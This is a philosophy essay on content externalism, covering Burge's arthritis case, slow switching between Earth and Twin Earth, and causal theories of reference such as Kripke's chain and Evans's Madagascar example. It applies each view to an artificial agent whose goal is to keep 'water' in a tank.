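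Alternatively, her goal stays attached to the ailments that "arthritis" covered when she formed it, and the drug achieves it completely. *Other Bodies* gives this some support. Burge argued there that English speakers who visited Twin Earth and called XYZ "water" would be mistaken, because they would still be speaking English. But those visitors have a community at home that still uses the word in the old way. Ruth never left her community, and nobody in it still uses "arthritis" in the old way.

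It may instead depend on whom Ruth defers to. If she defers to the doctors of the day, whoever they are, her goal follows their usage, but if she defers only to the usage she originally learned, her goal stays the same. She has probably never thought about this, and her willingness to accept a doctor's correction does not show which usage she defers to. In *Deference and Self-Knowledge*, Jackman similarly discusses an American who would let an English person correct their use of "chicory", but only because the American does not know that the word has a different meaning in England. Jackman argues that this willingness is not enough to change what the American is thinking about, although talking about chicory a lot in England, and never in America, might be.

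Similarly, Ruth might accept that thigh ailments are arthritis only because she assumes the doctor is telling her what the word has always covered. A better test is what she would say if she knew about the change. She might say she had meant the disease of the joints, or that she wanted to be rid of whatever doctors call arthritis. If nothing about her favors either answer, her goal may be indeterminate.

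The old usage seems the better default, at least at first. Presumably Ruth wants arthritis cured because of the suffering it causes, and a change in medical vocabulary gives her no new reason to care about thigh ailments. But that default becomes less convincing if she spends the next thirty years reading about arthritis in the new sense, talking about it and giving money to arthritis charities. The same problem arises when someone moves from one speech community to another without noticing, and some philosophers hold that later usage can help determine what a speaker meant earlier.

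### Is Bert's belief about a word?

Some critics of Burge say that Bert is mistaken about English rather than about his body. On their view, he believes that the word "arthritis" applies to the ailment in his thigh. That belief is false in his actual community and true in the imagined one, but his thoughts about the ailment itself could be the same in both. Iacona (1999), in *Mental arthritis*, reformulates the thought experiment along these lines.

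Burge's general reply to attempts to reinterpret what people say was that we normally take speakers literally, even when they do not fully understand their words. A man who says that he has arthritis in his thigh is telling us about his thigh. He may well have a false belief about the word too, but it need not be his only false belief. The details of the case support Burge, because Bert arrives with a fear about his health, and after the correction he still wants to know what is wrong with him. The third step also concerns his true beliefs, such as the belief that his wrists hurt more than his ankles. These involve no mistake about English, so there is much less reason to treat them as beliefs about a word.

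The proposal is even less plausible for goals. If Ruth's goal were for people to stop suffering from anything called "arthritis", its content would stay the same when the doctors changed their usage, and only the ailments it covered would change. But then we could achieve her goal by persuading everyone to stop using the word, and Ruth would hardly think she had got what she wanted.

### Does Bert have the concept at all?

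A different objection is that Bert does not understand "arthritis" well enough to have the concept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes versions of it to Kent Bach, Tim Crane and Gabriel Segal. Bach argued that the odd conclusions Bert will draw about his illness, such as that it could spread to his thigh, are evidence that he has some other concept. If that concept is tharthritis in both communities, the difference Burge claimed to find disappears. Bert's belief about his thigh would then be true, though he expressed it in a misleading way. Even some of Burge's critics are reluctant to say this. Wikforss, in *Social Externalism and Non-Empirical Errors*, explores a reply on behalf of internalism but does not find it attractive to give Bert a concept of his own.

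Burge replied that we do not ordinarily require full understanding before we attribute a belief to someone. We say that Bert thinks he has arthritis, and we hold him to the usual meaning of the word because he has accepted responsibility to the community's conventions. Burge conceded, however, that people who only partly understand a concept also have some other content that roughly captures their own understanding. His critics ask why we should then say that Bert also has the concept of arthritis. According to the encyclopedia, Burge never made clear how much understanding is enough.

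Bert's reaction to being corrected is some evidence for Burge's view. He says that he was wrong to think he had arthritis in his thigh. If he was thinking about tharthritis, his belief was true, and he is now mistaken about what he believed a few minutes ago. Jackman points out that Bert has not forgotten anything, so internalists seem to have to conclude, awkwardly, that he never knew what he was thinking. They would have to say something similar whenever people accept this kind of correction. Akeel Bilgrami replies that people who accept a correction think only that they spoke in a way that made them hard to understand, not that they believed something false. Jackman finds this implausible as a general claim about psychology. Still, people may describe their old beliefs in their new vocabulary without noticing, so Bert's account of his mistake is not conclusive.

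In the 1980s, Brian Loar gave internalists a stronger argument, which Segal later developed. Suppose Bert goes to France and learns the word "arthrite", which means arthritis. He correctly learns that arthrite affects only joints, but does not realise that the word translates the English one he already knows. He will now say in English that he has arthritis in his thigh and deny this in French. He is confused about translation but rational, so he must be thinking about arthritis in two different ways.

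An externalist can accept this and still hold that both ways of thinking are about the same ailments, because English and French doctors apply their words to the same ones. Knowing which ailments those are may be enough to settle a goal's satisfaction conditions. Bert could want a cure for arthritis and have no interest in one for arthrite, but any drug that cured arthritis would also cure arthrite.

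### People who do not defer

Suppose that Ruth has a brother, Carl, who does not care how doctors use the word "arthritis". He means by it any ache of a certain sort, in the thigh or anywhere else, and would not accept correction from a dictionary. *Social Externalism and Conceptual Falsehood* contrasts speakers who readily accept correction, whose understanding is dim but standard, with speakers who stubbornly refuse it, whose understanding is deviant. If this is right, Carl's goal already covered aches in the thigh before the doctors changed their usage, and the change does not affect it.

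But one could also read Burge as saying that the community's conventions bind anyone who speaks its language, even if they won't accept correction. Carl would then have the same concept as everyone else, and a false belief about arthritis that he refuses to give up. This reading seems too strict if he has explained exactly what he means and consistently sticks to it. It is more reasonable if he says "arthritis" to his doctor, expects the doctor to understand him, and insists on his own usage only when they disagree.

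Refusing to defer to other people would not make all of Carl's thoughts independent of his surroundings. Even if he ignored what everyone says about water, what he meant by the word could still depend on what was in his local lake, as it did for the two Oscars.

There could be whole communities of people like Carl. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, who have written about whether the languages of AI systems might work differently from ours, argue that neither externalism nor internalism is a necessary truth. Their reason, which Eklund quotes in *AI and Alien Languages*, is that the classic arguments for externalism, including Burge's, start from contingent facts about our own languages. Eklund agrees that some people could use "water" for XYZ as well, because a description associated with the word determined what it applied to. But he points out that externalism could still be necessary. Perhaps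 no creature could have thoughts at all without the right relations to its environment, even if facts inside the creature then determined which of its thoughts had the same content. Or perhaps every possible language must follow some externalist rule, but which rule is contingent.

If different communities follow different rules, something presumably determines which rules a community follows, and we can then ask what determines that. Cappelen and Dever are willing to accept an endless series of such questions. Eklund is sceptical, and suggests that there may instead be a single general theory covering every possible language, from which the rules for particular languages follow. Under such a theory, other people's usage might help to fix the content of a person's words only to the extent that the person defers to them. This could be a necessary truth even though it is contingent whether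 anybody defers. Ruth's goal might then change with the doctors' usage while Carl's stayed the same, although the same rule applied to both.

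## Slow switching: what happens to a mind that is moved

Putnam and Burge compared thinkers who never move. Oscar1 has always lived on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth, and Bert spends his whole life in one community or the other. If Putnam's and Burge's arguments work, two thinkers can be alike internally but differ in the content of their thoughts. It does not follow that one thinker's content will change after a move, because a thinker who moves keeps its history. On its first morning by the new lake, the agent with the tank has surroundings like Oscar2's and a past like Oscar1's. The two Oscars differ in both surroundings and past, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters to content.

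Two people who have always lived in different countries probably have different birthplaces, addresses and accents. If one of them emigrates, her birthplace stays the same, her address changes at once, and her accent may drift over several years. When a thinker moves, the content of her thoughts could behave like any of these three, and in each case the two Oscars, who never move, would still be thinking about different liquids.

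On one version of externalism, a word's origin would fix its content, and moving the speaker would not change it. On Kripke's account of names, somebody first gives a thing its name and other people pick the name up from one another in a chain, so each speaker refers to whatever was first given the name. If "water" works this way, the traveller's word belongs to a chain that began on Earth. Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, notes that the word might then go on referring to H2O however long the traveller stayed on Twin Earth. Stubbs finds this implausible and concludes that followers of Kripke cannot be committed to such a simple account. But this objection assumes that the content eventually changes, so it gives no independent reason to think that it does.

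### Burge's traveller

Most externalists expect the content of a person's thoughts to change gradually after a move, as an accent does. The usual source is a case that Burge published in 1988, which Kraay (2002) quotes at length in *Externalism, Memory, and Self-Knowledge*. A person goes back and forth between Earth and Twin Earth without knowing it, and stays on each planet "long enough to acquire concepts and perceptions appropriate to that situation". After decades, someone tells the traveller about the switches and asks when they happened. The traveller cannot say, because life seemed normal throughout.

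Burge asked whether people can know their own thoughts if externalism is true, and most later writers on slow switching have asked the same question. To answer it, he could simply suppose that each stay lasts long enough for the person to acquire a new concept. Other writers are not much more exact. Stubbs has the change happen "not long after a switch", while Jackman (2015), in *Externalism, metasemantic contextualism, and self-knowledge*, allows a few years.

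The change should not be immediate. On the first morning, everything the traveller has ever drunk came from Earth, and he learned the word "water" from people there. If he says his glass contains water, he seems to be making the same mistake Oscar1 would have made if he had called the XYZ in a smuggled jug "water".

After forty years, this verdict is harder to accept. Nearly everything he believes about "water" now comes from XYZ, including which pipes leak and how long the kettle takes. If his word still stood for H2O, most of these beliefs would be false, and every day for forty years he would have failed to get the drink of water he wanted. Like the argument about Oscar2's daily requests, this is not a proof. If a man's friend were secretly replaced by an identical twin, the man could be wrong about whom he was meeting for just as long. But the man cares about his friend in particular,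 and the traveller has no such interest in the liquid he grew up with, so it seems more reasonable to say that the traveller's word has come to stand for the liquid he uses it to get.

Followers of Burge can also give a social reason. As Stubbs explains it, the traveller eventually leaves one linguistic community and joins another, in which "water" means something else. This need not happen when his physical surroundings change. If his whole village moved with him and spoke to nobody else, he would still belong to his old linguistic community despite living with a new liquid.

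### Does the old concept survive?

Suppose the content does change. Jackman describes John, who unknowingly goes to Twin Earth at age 12. At 52, he remembers swimming in Lake Ontario when he was 11 and thinking that the water was freezing. Is he remembering H2O?

If the new concept has replaced the old one, John can no longer think about H2O, so his memory is now about XYZ. Peter Ludlow, Anthony Brueckner, Michael Tye and Sven Bernecker have all defended some version of this view. Since John never swam in XYZ as a boy, the memory is false. Ludlow came to accept this consequence, but argued that such memories are still useful. Someone who learned on Earth that people can drown in water will now believe that people can drown in XYZ, which is worth knowing. Kraay replies that, on this view, the traveller can no longer remember what he used to think, although he has not forgotten anything in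 the ordinary sense. The view still has supporters, including de Sá Pereira (2016), who holds in *A Defense of Presentist Externalism* that the environment at the time of recall fixes what a memory is about.

The alternative is that John has gained a second concept and kept the first. Burge, John Gibbons and Kraay favour this view. Burge wrote in 1998 that "displacement was never part of the switching cases", at least as he understood them. Gibbons observed that contact with a new substance can easily give someone a new concept, but that it is not clear how it could take an old one away. Paul Boghossian assumed replacement in his argument about memory and self-knowledge, but said he found addition the more interesting possibility.

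If the new concept replaces the old one, the agent's goal of keeping water in the tank becomes a goal about XYZ. If the new concept is added to the old one, the agent has both, and we still have to ask which one its goal contains. Burge thought that memory normally preserves the content of an earlier thought through a causal connection to it. A goal that the agent formed on Earth and has kept since might retain its content in the same way, and so still be about H2O. But if the agent looks at the lake each morning and decides again to fill the tank, that decision is presumably about XYZ. The agent could then have two goals that it would express in the same words, and a tank of XYZ would satisfy only one of them.

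Kraay treats the disagreement between Burge and Ludlow as partly empirical, and complains that neither offers scientific evidence. Richardson, in *Slow Switching And The Psychology Of Memory*, likewise argues that philosophers on both sides have overlooked what scientists know about memory. If people largely rebuild their memories from what they currently believe, the causal connection that Burge relied on may be weaker than he supposed. But finding that John's record of the lake had survived intact would not by itself settle the disagreement, because Ludlow could accept this and say that the record is now about XYZ.

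"Water" may also come to cover both liquids, either permanently or only during the change. Bernecker considered this for the period just after a move, and Kraay thinks it relatively uncontroversial at that stage. It fits what Putnam said about jade, since the traveller's samples now include two substances. But "jade" has long applied to both minerals, whereas the traveller started with only one liquid. If his concept widens, he has acquired a goal that is easier to achieve without deciding to change his goal.

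Finally, it could become indeterminate which liquid the word stands for. Hartry Field developed a theory of this kind of indeterminacy in the 1970s, and Jackman suggests in an earlier paper that it is likely when someone keeps switching between two communities. If so, the word's reference may be indeterminate for Burge's traveller, who goes back and forth for decades, even if it isn't for John, who moves once and stays.

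### Interpreting the traveller

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jane Heal and Sanford Goldberg are almost the only externalists who have discussed at any length how to choose among these outcomes.

Heal considered a traveller, long settled on Twin Earth, who says that he drinks nothing but water now, though years ago he drank water with gin in it. The word "water" presumably means the same in both halves of the remark. If we start with the first half, he is talking about what is in front of him, so "water" stands for XYZ, and he is falsely claiming to have drunk XYZ with gin. We could equally start with the second half, where he is remembering drinks he had on Earth. Then "water" stands for H2O, and he is falsely claiming that H2O is all he drinks now. Heal saw no obvious reason to prefer the first argument, and thought that the better interpretation might depend on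 our purposes.

Someone who thinks the traveller has two concepts can deny that "water" means the same thing throughout his remark. On that reading, both halves are true. But the traveller would be surprised to hear that he had changed the subject halfway through, because he thinks the only change is that he gave up gin.

Goals can link the past and the present in the same way. Suppose the agent wants to always have as much water in store as it had last midsummer, when it was still on Earth. If "water" stands for XYZ throughout, the agent had none last midsummer, so an empty tank satisfies the goal. If "water" stands for H2O throughout, no amount of XYZ satisfies it. The agent's behavior best fits a third interpretation, that it wants as much XYZ now as it had H2O then. But the agent thinks it is comparing two amounts of the same liquid.

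Heal also asked when a switch would be complete, since in the first few days the traveller might still explain "water" by mentioning the ice he skated on last winter. She argued that we can use words for natural kinds only because we remember particular specimens and can generally recognise them again. The traveller would therefore need new specimens that he can identify, and these would have to replace the old ones as the standard.

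Heal (1998) says in her summary that the switch will probably never be complete. The traveller's memories keep their content, but he has confused two natural kinds. This is plausible as long as he still remembers the ice. He is rather like someone who has met identical twins on different occasions and believes they are one person. If that person says "I want to see my friend again", it may be a mistake to insist that the wish is for one twin or the other.

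Goldberg was more willing to give definite answers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed in 2005 that we should normally interpret travellers by where they are now, but that the old interpretation, based on Earth, still applies to a traveller who has only just arrived. It may also apply if a belief would be reasonable only on that interpretation, or if the traveller means to report a particular remembered event that happened on Earth, as when Heal's traveller means the stuff he mixed with gin. It is unclear whether either of these last two conditions is enough by itself, but Goldberg thought either would be enough if the traveller would also reject the new interpretation on learning of the switch.

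These rules mainly concern beliefs and memories, but they suggest a way to treat goals. The goal "keep water in the tank" does not refer to any past event, so by default it would come to concern XYZ. "Taste the water from my grandmother's well again" refers back to an earlier experience, so it would still concern H2O. Asking what the traveller would say on learning the truth is also useful, but the answer can be ambiguous. An agent that hears about the move and says "then this isn't what I wanted" may be reporting what it wanted all along or forming a new preference.

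Jackman thinks that Goldberg describes roughly the right pattern but does not explain it. Bernecker had similarly complained that defenders of addition offer no mechanism to determine which concept is in use on which occasion. Jackman's explanation starts from the principle that, when a speaker's commitments conflict, we should interpret their words to preserve the commitments they would keep if they noticed the conflict. How much each commitment matters depends on what the speaker is doing. When John is simply reminiscing about his youth, it matters most that he really did feel that freezing water, so he is probably thinking of H2O. When he mentions the same swim because he is deciding whether to take his children to the lake, his beliefs about the lake to the north and his children's complaints matter more, so he is probably thinking of XYZ. On other occasions he may mean anything that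 serves the purpose. If he says that since the age of 7 he has felt "off" all day unless he splashed cold water on his face, both H2O and XYZ seem to count.

On this view, John keeps his old commitments, but they outweigh the new ones on fewer occasions as he spends more time on Twin Earth. This seems to explain remarks better than standing goals. A remark is made on a particular occasion, while the agent's goal of keeping water in the tank lasts all year, through many occasions and long periods of inactivity. We would need to decide which of these occasions counts, or else accept that what the agent wants varies with what it is doing. The best way to decide is probably to ask what the agent would treat as most important if it had to choose between the liquids, but an agent that has never faced that choice may have no settled answer.

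### Ordinary moves

Ludlow argued in 1995 that switches happen in ordinary life. People often move between groups that use the same word differently, as the British and Americans do with "chicory" and "endive", and he thought their concepts could change without their noticing. Keith Butler extended this argument to physical differences. Suppose a brand of cola has slightly different recipes in Europe and the United States, and someone drinks it in both places without noticing the difference. Butler claimed that externalists must say she has two concepts of cola, and that the same applies to beers, pizzas and flowers.

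Others reply that genuine switches are rare. If willingness to accept correction is not enough to change what someone means by "chicory", as Jackman argues, many short visits will change nothing. Butler's cola drinker has not switched either, because a cola's brand depends on which company makes it, so a rival's drink would be a different cola even if the recipe were identical. The drinker would have switched only if an unrelated European company had happened to choose the same name.

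The reply seems right about cola. Someone who orders her usual brand in Paris and gets the European recipe has got what she wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that tap water also contains different things in different towns, but it would be odd to conclude that moving to the next town could give someone a new concept of water. A change in the environment matters only if the concept is sensitive to that kind of change.

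Some real moves resemble Burge's case. Jackman mentions people who move permanently from Britain to the United States without realising that "robin" refers to a different bird there, and who cannot tell the two birds apart. Suppose one of them wants robins to nest in her garden. If an American robin nests there in her first spring, she has probably not got what she wanted. After thirty years of feeding American robins and discussing them with her neighbours, it would be strange to tell her that she had never had a robin in the garden. But if she wanted robins because her father used to feed them, her wish might still be for the British bird, for the same reason as with the grandmother's well.

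### Inverted Earth

The traveller notices nothing in any of these cases, which raises the question of whether something stays the same even if the content changes. *Inverted Earth* (Block 1990) describes a planet where colours and colour words are both inverted. The sky is yellow and grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and grass "green". Scientists knock a woman out, put colour-inverting lenses in her eyes, change her skin pigment so that her own feet won't startle her, and leave her on the planet in place of her counterpart. The lenses cancel out the colour difference, so everything looks normal to her when she wakes up.

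Block held that her experience of the sky would eventually come to represent it as yellow, but that the sky would still look the same to her. Bartlett, in *On the correct treatment of Inverted Earth*, points out that Gilbert Harman had invented the case in 1982 to illustrate the opposite view, that how things look to someone depends on what the experience represents. On Harman's view, the sky would also come to look different to her, even without any relevant physical change in her.

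Both philosophers assumed that the content would change, but not everyone accepts this. Fred Dretske thought that what an experience represents depends on what the senses evolved to indicate. Moving someone does not change where her ancestors evolved, so on his view her experience would still represent the sky as blue. Michael Tye defended for several pages the view that both content and appearance would change, but abandoned it because he could not say how the sky would look to her partway through the change. This difficulty seems less serious for thoughts. A concept could cover two liquids for a while, or be indeterminate between them, but it is hard to imagine the sky looking indeterminate between blue and yellow.

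Bartlett also observes that we treat a failure to notice change differently in the two cases. If the woman notices no change in how the sky looks, most people take this as strong evidence that its look has not changed. If John notices no change in his thoughts about "water", few people take this to show that their content is the same. An agent that feels no different about its goal could therefore still have a new one. Suppose the woman has always wanted a blue front door. After many years she buys yellow paint that her neighbours call "blue", and the door looks exactly as she had imagined it. If she wanted a door that looked that way to her, she has got it, even if the content of her colour concepts has changed. But if she wanted a door of a certain colour, whether she has got it depends on whether that content has changed.

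### A traveller in whom nothing changes

Bartlett says that a Twin Earth case can compare two people, or one person at two times, but that it counts against internalism only if there is no relevant physical difference. Otherwise an internalist can use the physical difference to explain the mental one. The usual traveller does change physically, since he forms many new memories during forty years on Twin Earth. Externalists can instead compare him with a counterpart on Earth whose brain changed in exactly the same way. Those changes then cannot explain any difference in content between the two.

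The change in content may still have required those changes in the brain. Suppose two identical film cameras, one on each planet, photograph lakes that look the same. The prints match in every detail, so what is on the film cannot explain why one print shows H2O and the other XYZ. But without film, neither camera would have taken a picture. Similarly, the traveller might need his new memories to think about the new liquid, even though they do not determine which liquid it is.

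This matters for systems that change less than people do. The table compares a wholly fixed system with an agent that has a fixed program and a growing memory.

| What the usual traveller acquires | Fixed program, growing memory | Wholly fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| Memories of the new liquid | Yes, as stored records | No |
| New samples to recognise again | Yes, if it stores enough detail | No |
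| Information from conversations | Yes, if it stores what people say | No |
| Physical dealings with the new liquid | Yes | Yes |
| Neighbours who use the word differently | Yes | Yes |

The agent with a growing memory meets most of the conditions in the argument for gradual change, but whether its goal changes may depend on how it stores that goal. If it uses one concept of water for both its goal and its new records, a change in that concept will affect both. If the instruction to fill the tank comes with its own record of a sample from Earth, and the agent always treats that sample as the standard, its goal could still be about H2O after its other thoughts came to be about XYZ.

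The wholly fixed system, by contrast, could never make the switch on Heal's account, because it cannot remember new specimens. If, like the float valve, it has never had any records, it would have no concept of water at all on her account of natural kind words. It is also hard to see how such a system could add a second concept to its first. John's two concepts are at least associated with different memories, but in the fixed system the same inner state responds to the lake in the same way every day.

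Under Goldberg's default, we should perhaps still interpret the system in relation to its new surroundings, but the default has an exception for recent arrivals. John stops being a recent arrival partly because of what he has learned and done since he came. The fixed system has learned nothing, so its ten-thousandth day differs from its first only in how much time has passed. We also can't ask what it would say if it knew about the move, because it would no longer be wholly fixed if it learned of it.

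Jackman's account also gives an odd result, because it predicts no slow switch for a system whose commitments are fixed. Suppose that some of these commitments are about whatever is in front of the system, such as that the lake outside holds water, that others are about the liquid it used on Earth, and that their relative importance never changes. If the commitments about the lake are more important, the content should change on arrival; otherwise, it should never change.

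An externalist could still say that the last two rows of the table are enough. Perhaps years of pumping XYZ, among people who call it "water", gradually change what the system's states are about without changing anything inside it. Burge's traveller does not support this, because he acquires new concepts and perceptions during each stay. Dennett's coin detector is a closer comparison, since nothing inside it changes when it goes to Panama. But on Dennett's view, what it detects depends on what its new owners want it to accept, so that could change the day they install it rather than after years of use.

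## Causal history: how a name or concept comes to refer to something else

Whether years of pumping XYZ could change what a system's states are about depends on how words and concepts come to refer to things and what keeps them referring to those things. Philosophers have worked out answers mostly for proper names, and most start from Kripke's work.

### Kripke's chain

Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Many people who know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist can still talk about him, although that description fits plenty of others. Kripke explained this by a chain of communication, in a passage that *Reference and Causal Chains* (Bianchi, 2020) quotes. Feynman's parents named him and talked about him to their friends, who talked to other people, until the name reached a speaker who may not remember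 where he heard it. That speaker refers to Feynman because the chain leads back to Feynman.

A link in the chain preserves reference only if the person learning the name intends to use it for the same thing as the person he heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark starts a new chain. Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, complains that critics often take Kripke to require this intention every time a speaker uses the name, when he required it only at the time of learning. After that, Devitt holds, the speaker needs only an ability to use the name, acquired through the right causal history, and need not know that he borrowed it.

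People can pass on words for natural kinds in the same way. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998), the first speakers can use samples to fix what such a word applies to, as Putnam's teacher did with the glass, and other people borrow the word from them.

Taken as a complete theory, this implies that a moved thinker keeps its old referents however long it stays, as Stubbs noted. The agent's goal would still be to keep H2O in the tank. This holds for a wholly fixed system as much as for an agent with a growing memory, because if successful reference needs only an ability with the right history, a system that acquired the ability on Earth and never changed again still meets that requirement.

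### Madagascar

The best-known objection comes from *The Causal Theory of Names* (Evans 1973). *The Vagaries of Reference* (Michaelson 2022) gives a simplified version of its example. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland. Marco Polo heard the name from sailors and meant to use it as they did, but somehow came to believe that the place was an island. Because of his *Travels*, European mapmakers drew a large island off the east coast of Africa and labelled it "Madagascar". Around 1500 a Portuguese captain, Diogo Dias, was blown off course, found a large island, and supposed it was the one on the map. Everyone in the chain intended to preserve the name's reference, yet it now refers to the island.

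Dias in fact called the island Saint Lawrence, and *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the sixteenth century, but the objection does not depend on these details. Evans also imagined two babies who are accidentally swapped after their mothers have named them. One grows up with everyone calling him Jack, although the mother who chose that name gave it to the other baby.

Evans complained that the causal theory makes the capacity to refer a "magic trick" that nobody can lose once it has been passed on. According to Evans, the same mechanism gives a word its meaning and preserves it. This mechanism has to keep working, so it can also attach the word to something else.

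Evans himself proposed that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. The source is whatever caused them to have that information, even if something else fits it better. Noonan, in *The Problem of Reference Change*, recounts Evans's example of an impostor who takes Napoleon's place. If the swap happened while Napoleon was an unknown officer, nearly everything we believe about "Napoleon" comes from the impostor, and the name refers to him. If it happened just before Waterloo, the name refers to the original man, and we should say that Napoleon did not fight at Waterloo.

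The agent's relevant information is what it has stored about "water", such as how it tastes and how quickly it drains from the tank. At first, nearly all of this information comes from H2O. If XYZ later becomes the dominant source, the agent's goal becomes a goal for XYZ. A wholly fixed system never gets new information, so H2O remains the dominant source and the system's goal stays the same.

Dominance depends on how much the information matters to speakers as well as on how much of it there is. In another of Evans's stories, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and decades later the old villagers mistake a newly arrived hermit for him. Younger villagers pick up the name, and the old ones die. If the young know "Turnip" mainly as the hermit on the hill, the name now refers to the hermit. But if the old stories about the young man matter enough to them, they would say on learning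 the truth that the hermit isn't Turnip, and in that case the name still refers to the man who left. So an agent that especially valued the water of its old lake might keep a goal for H2O even when most of its information came from XYZ.

Noonan objects that this use of people's reactions makes Evans's theory hard to distinguish from the description theory it was meant to replace. A description theorist can use the same reactions to decide which descriptions matter most, including causal ones such as "the source of these stories", and will then reach the same verdicts. Even if Noonan is right, what the agent refers to still depends on its surroundings, because which liquid fits the description "the liquid most of my information comes from" depends on where the agent has been.

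Kripke had a reply, which he admitted was vague. Suppose two people see Smith in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves. The name refers to Jones, although in a sense they are talking about Smith. Kripke suggested that when a mistake like this becomes habitual throughout a community, the new intention can override the old one, and we can then no longer legitimately trace the chain back to before the shift. He offered only a "picture" of reference, so he was not committed to the view that a thinker moved to a new environment must keep its old referents forever.

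### Repeated groundings

Michael Devitt has spent much of his career developing the picture into a theory. He calls the perceptual encounter that ties a name to a thing a "grounding", and holds that the first naming is only one of many. Each time people use a name because they are looking at its bearer, they ground it again. Devitt argues in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names* (2025) that reference changes when the pattern of groundings changes. Sailors who looked at the island and said "Madagascar" were grounding the name in the island, and eventually there were enough of these groundings for the name to refer to it.

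Devitt distinguishes what a speaker has in mind from what the speaker's word conventionally refers to. His example is a journalist who sees General Westmoreland at his desk during the Vietnam War and remarks that Napoleon is inventing his body count. The journalist has Westmoreland in mind, but the name still refers to Napoleon. Similarly, when the agent thinks "there's water in the lake" on its first morning, it can have in mind the XYZ in front of it, although its concept of water still refers to H2O. If it then decides to pump some of *that* into the tank, pumping XYZ will satisfy that goal. The standing goal of keeping water in the tank does not come from looking at any particular lake, so it should remain a goal about H2O until the concept comes to refer to something else.

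Devitt's theory leaves room for disagreement about whose groundings matter. Bianchi argues that Devitt explains a name's conventional reference by what individual speakers have in mind, whereas for Kripke speakers are mostly consumers of names that their community supplies. Evans later distinguished a name's producers, who have dealings with its bearer, from its consumers, who rely on the producers for their information. The agent handles the lake's contents every day, so it looks like a producer of information about "water". A system that had only read about water would be a consumer, and might inherit the word's reference from the people who wrote the text.

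### Starting a new practice

Michaelson defends the causal theory differently, by rejecting the assumption that what an utterance refers to depends only on facts up to the time of the utterance. Events often acquire features after they happen. If Louis Armstrong's improvised vocals on "Heebie Jeebies" were the first scat singing, this is partly because other people took up the style. Similarly, when Dias first called the island "Madagascar", he was either making a mere mistake or unintentionally naming it, depending on what happened next. People went on using the name to coordinate their thoughts and actions around the island, so he had named it. This resembles temporal externalism, the view that later usage can help determine what a word or thought meant earlier.

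A change of this sort seems too quick. Michaelson imagines a hermit, Olop, who lives in Madagascar until someone moves him, asleep, to an exact copy of the island on Twin Earth. Olop lives there alone, doesn't notice the difference, and still calls the place "Madagascar". By analogy with Dias, Olop names the new island the first time he looks at it and uses the word, but most philosophers would expect the change in reference to take much longer.

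Michaelson's preferred answer is that Olop's first use of the name belongs to both the old practice and a new one. We can say what the name refers to relative to each practice, but it is hard to say what it refers to overall until the old practice dies out or Olop's attachment to it becomes weak enough. In the tank case, this means XYZ satisfies the agent's goal relative to the new practice but not the old one.

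A wholly fixed system would coordinate its actions around the new lake every day, which might be enough to establish a new practice, but nothing inside it could weaken its attachment to the old one. It might therefore belong to both practices forever. This goes beyond Michaelson's claims, since his account is about names and he mentions natural kinds only in passing.

Sainsbury (2025), in *"Adequate Ideas" and Proper Names*, defends Kripke by denying that a name can change its referent. Two men called David have separate names with the same spelling, and share a name only in the sense that a book of baby names lists "David" once. On this view, Marco Polo tried to join the sailors' practice but inadvertently created a new name. The proposal saves the principle that a name keeps its referent, but largely by counting names according to what they refer to. We still need to know when the agent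 begins to use a new concept of water, and whether its old goal contains that concept or the original one.

### Which kind does a grounding pick out?

The account so far assumes that an encounter with a lake is enough to tie "water" to a particular kind of stuff, but the stuff in a lake on Earth belongs to several kinds, since it is H2O, a solvent, a drink and a liquid. This difficulty is called the *qua* problem, after the Latin for "as". Devitt and Kim Sterelny raised it using the example of the echidna, which is also a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate (quoted in Reinikainen 2024, *Defending the pure causal-historical theory of reference fixing for natural kind terms*), so someone who points at an echidna and names it has pointed at a member of all these kinds.

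The usual solution is to add a description. If the person means to name a species of animal, the name can't refer to mammals or vertebrates in general. But then the person must already have words or concepts for species and animals, and we have to explain how *those* got their reference. Children, for example, learn "dog" before "animal". The description could also be wrong. Kripke thought that if cats turned out to be demons, we should conclude that cats are not animals. If "cat" named a species of animal by description, we would instead have to conclude that there had never been any cats.

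Max Deutsch thinks causation can settle what a term refers to without a description. When hot acid shatters a glass beaker, the heat breaks it, not the acidity. Similarly, Deutsch argues, if Adam meets an elephant and names it, he does so because it is an elephant, not because it is loud. Papic (2024), in *Why the qua Problem has not Been Dissolved*, replies that an effect nearly always depends on many properties. The beaker would not have broken if the glass had been thicker. Adam would not have named the elephant if it had been microscopic or on the other side of the world, or if he had not intended to name anything. Causal relevance therefore leaves too many candidates for the referent.

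Reinikainen proposes that the word refers to the kind whose defining property explains most of the other properties the speaker perceived. Being a cat explains an animal's whiskers, hunting and cuteness, whereas being a mammal explains fewer of its features. Water's defining property is its molecular structure, which explains its boiling and freezing points and why so many substances dissolve in it. Reinikainen concedes that the proposal leaves some versions of the problem unsolved, such as why we name a whole cat rather than a temporary stage of one. The proposal also conflicts with Farkas's point about cracks, because it lets a hidden structure determine what a word refers to even if the speaker does not care about structure.

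In the tank example, we have to answer this question before asking whether the concept's reference has switched. If the agent's encounters on Earth tied its concept to H2O, later encounters with XYZ can shift its reference away from H2O. If they tied it to clear, drinkable liquids in general, each encounter with XYZ is another grounding in the same kind, so the goal never changes and a tank of XYZ satisfies it from the first day.

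### Counting groundings

Suppose that the groundings were in H2O, and that a concept refers to whichever liquid has more groundings. Devitt does not propose such a simple rule. Michaelson describes Devitt's theory as effectively a voting scheme, and objects that it must specify how much to discount older uses and how much extra weight to give to perception. The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how much depends on choices like these.

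The agent arrives with 10,000 groundings in H2O and adds 20 in XYZ every day. The two are equal after 500 days, and XYZ is ahead from day 501. If XYZ needed nine-tenths of the total instead of a bare majority, the change would take 4,500 days, or more than twelve years.

Older groundings might lose weight over time. If only the latest 1,000 count, XYZ has as many as H2O after 25 days, and after 50 days none of the H2O groundings count. A more gradual rule might halve the weight of every grounding each year. If the old groundings all have full weight on the day of the move, the two liquids then have equal weight after about 350 days.

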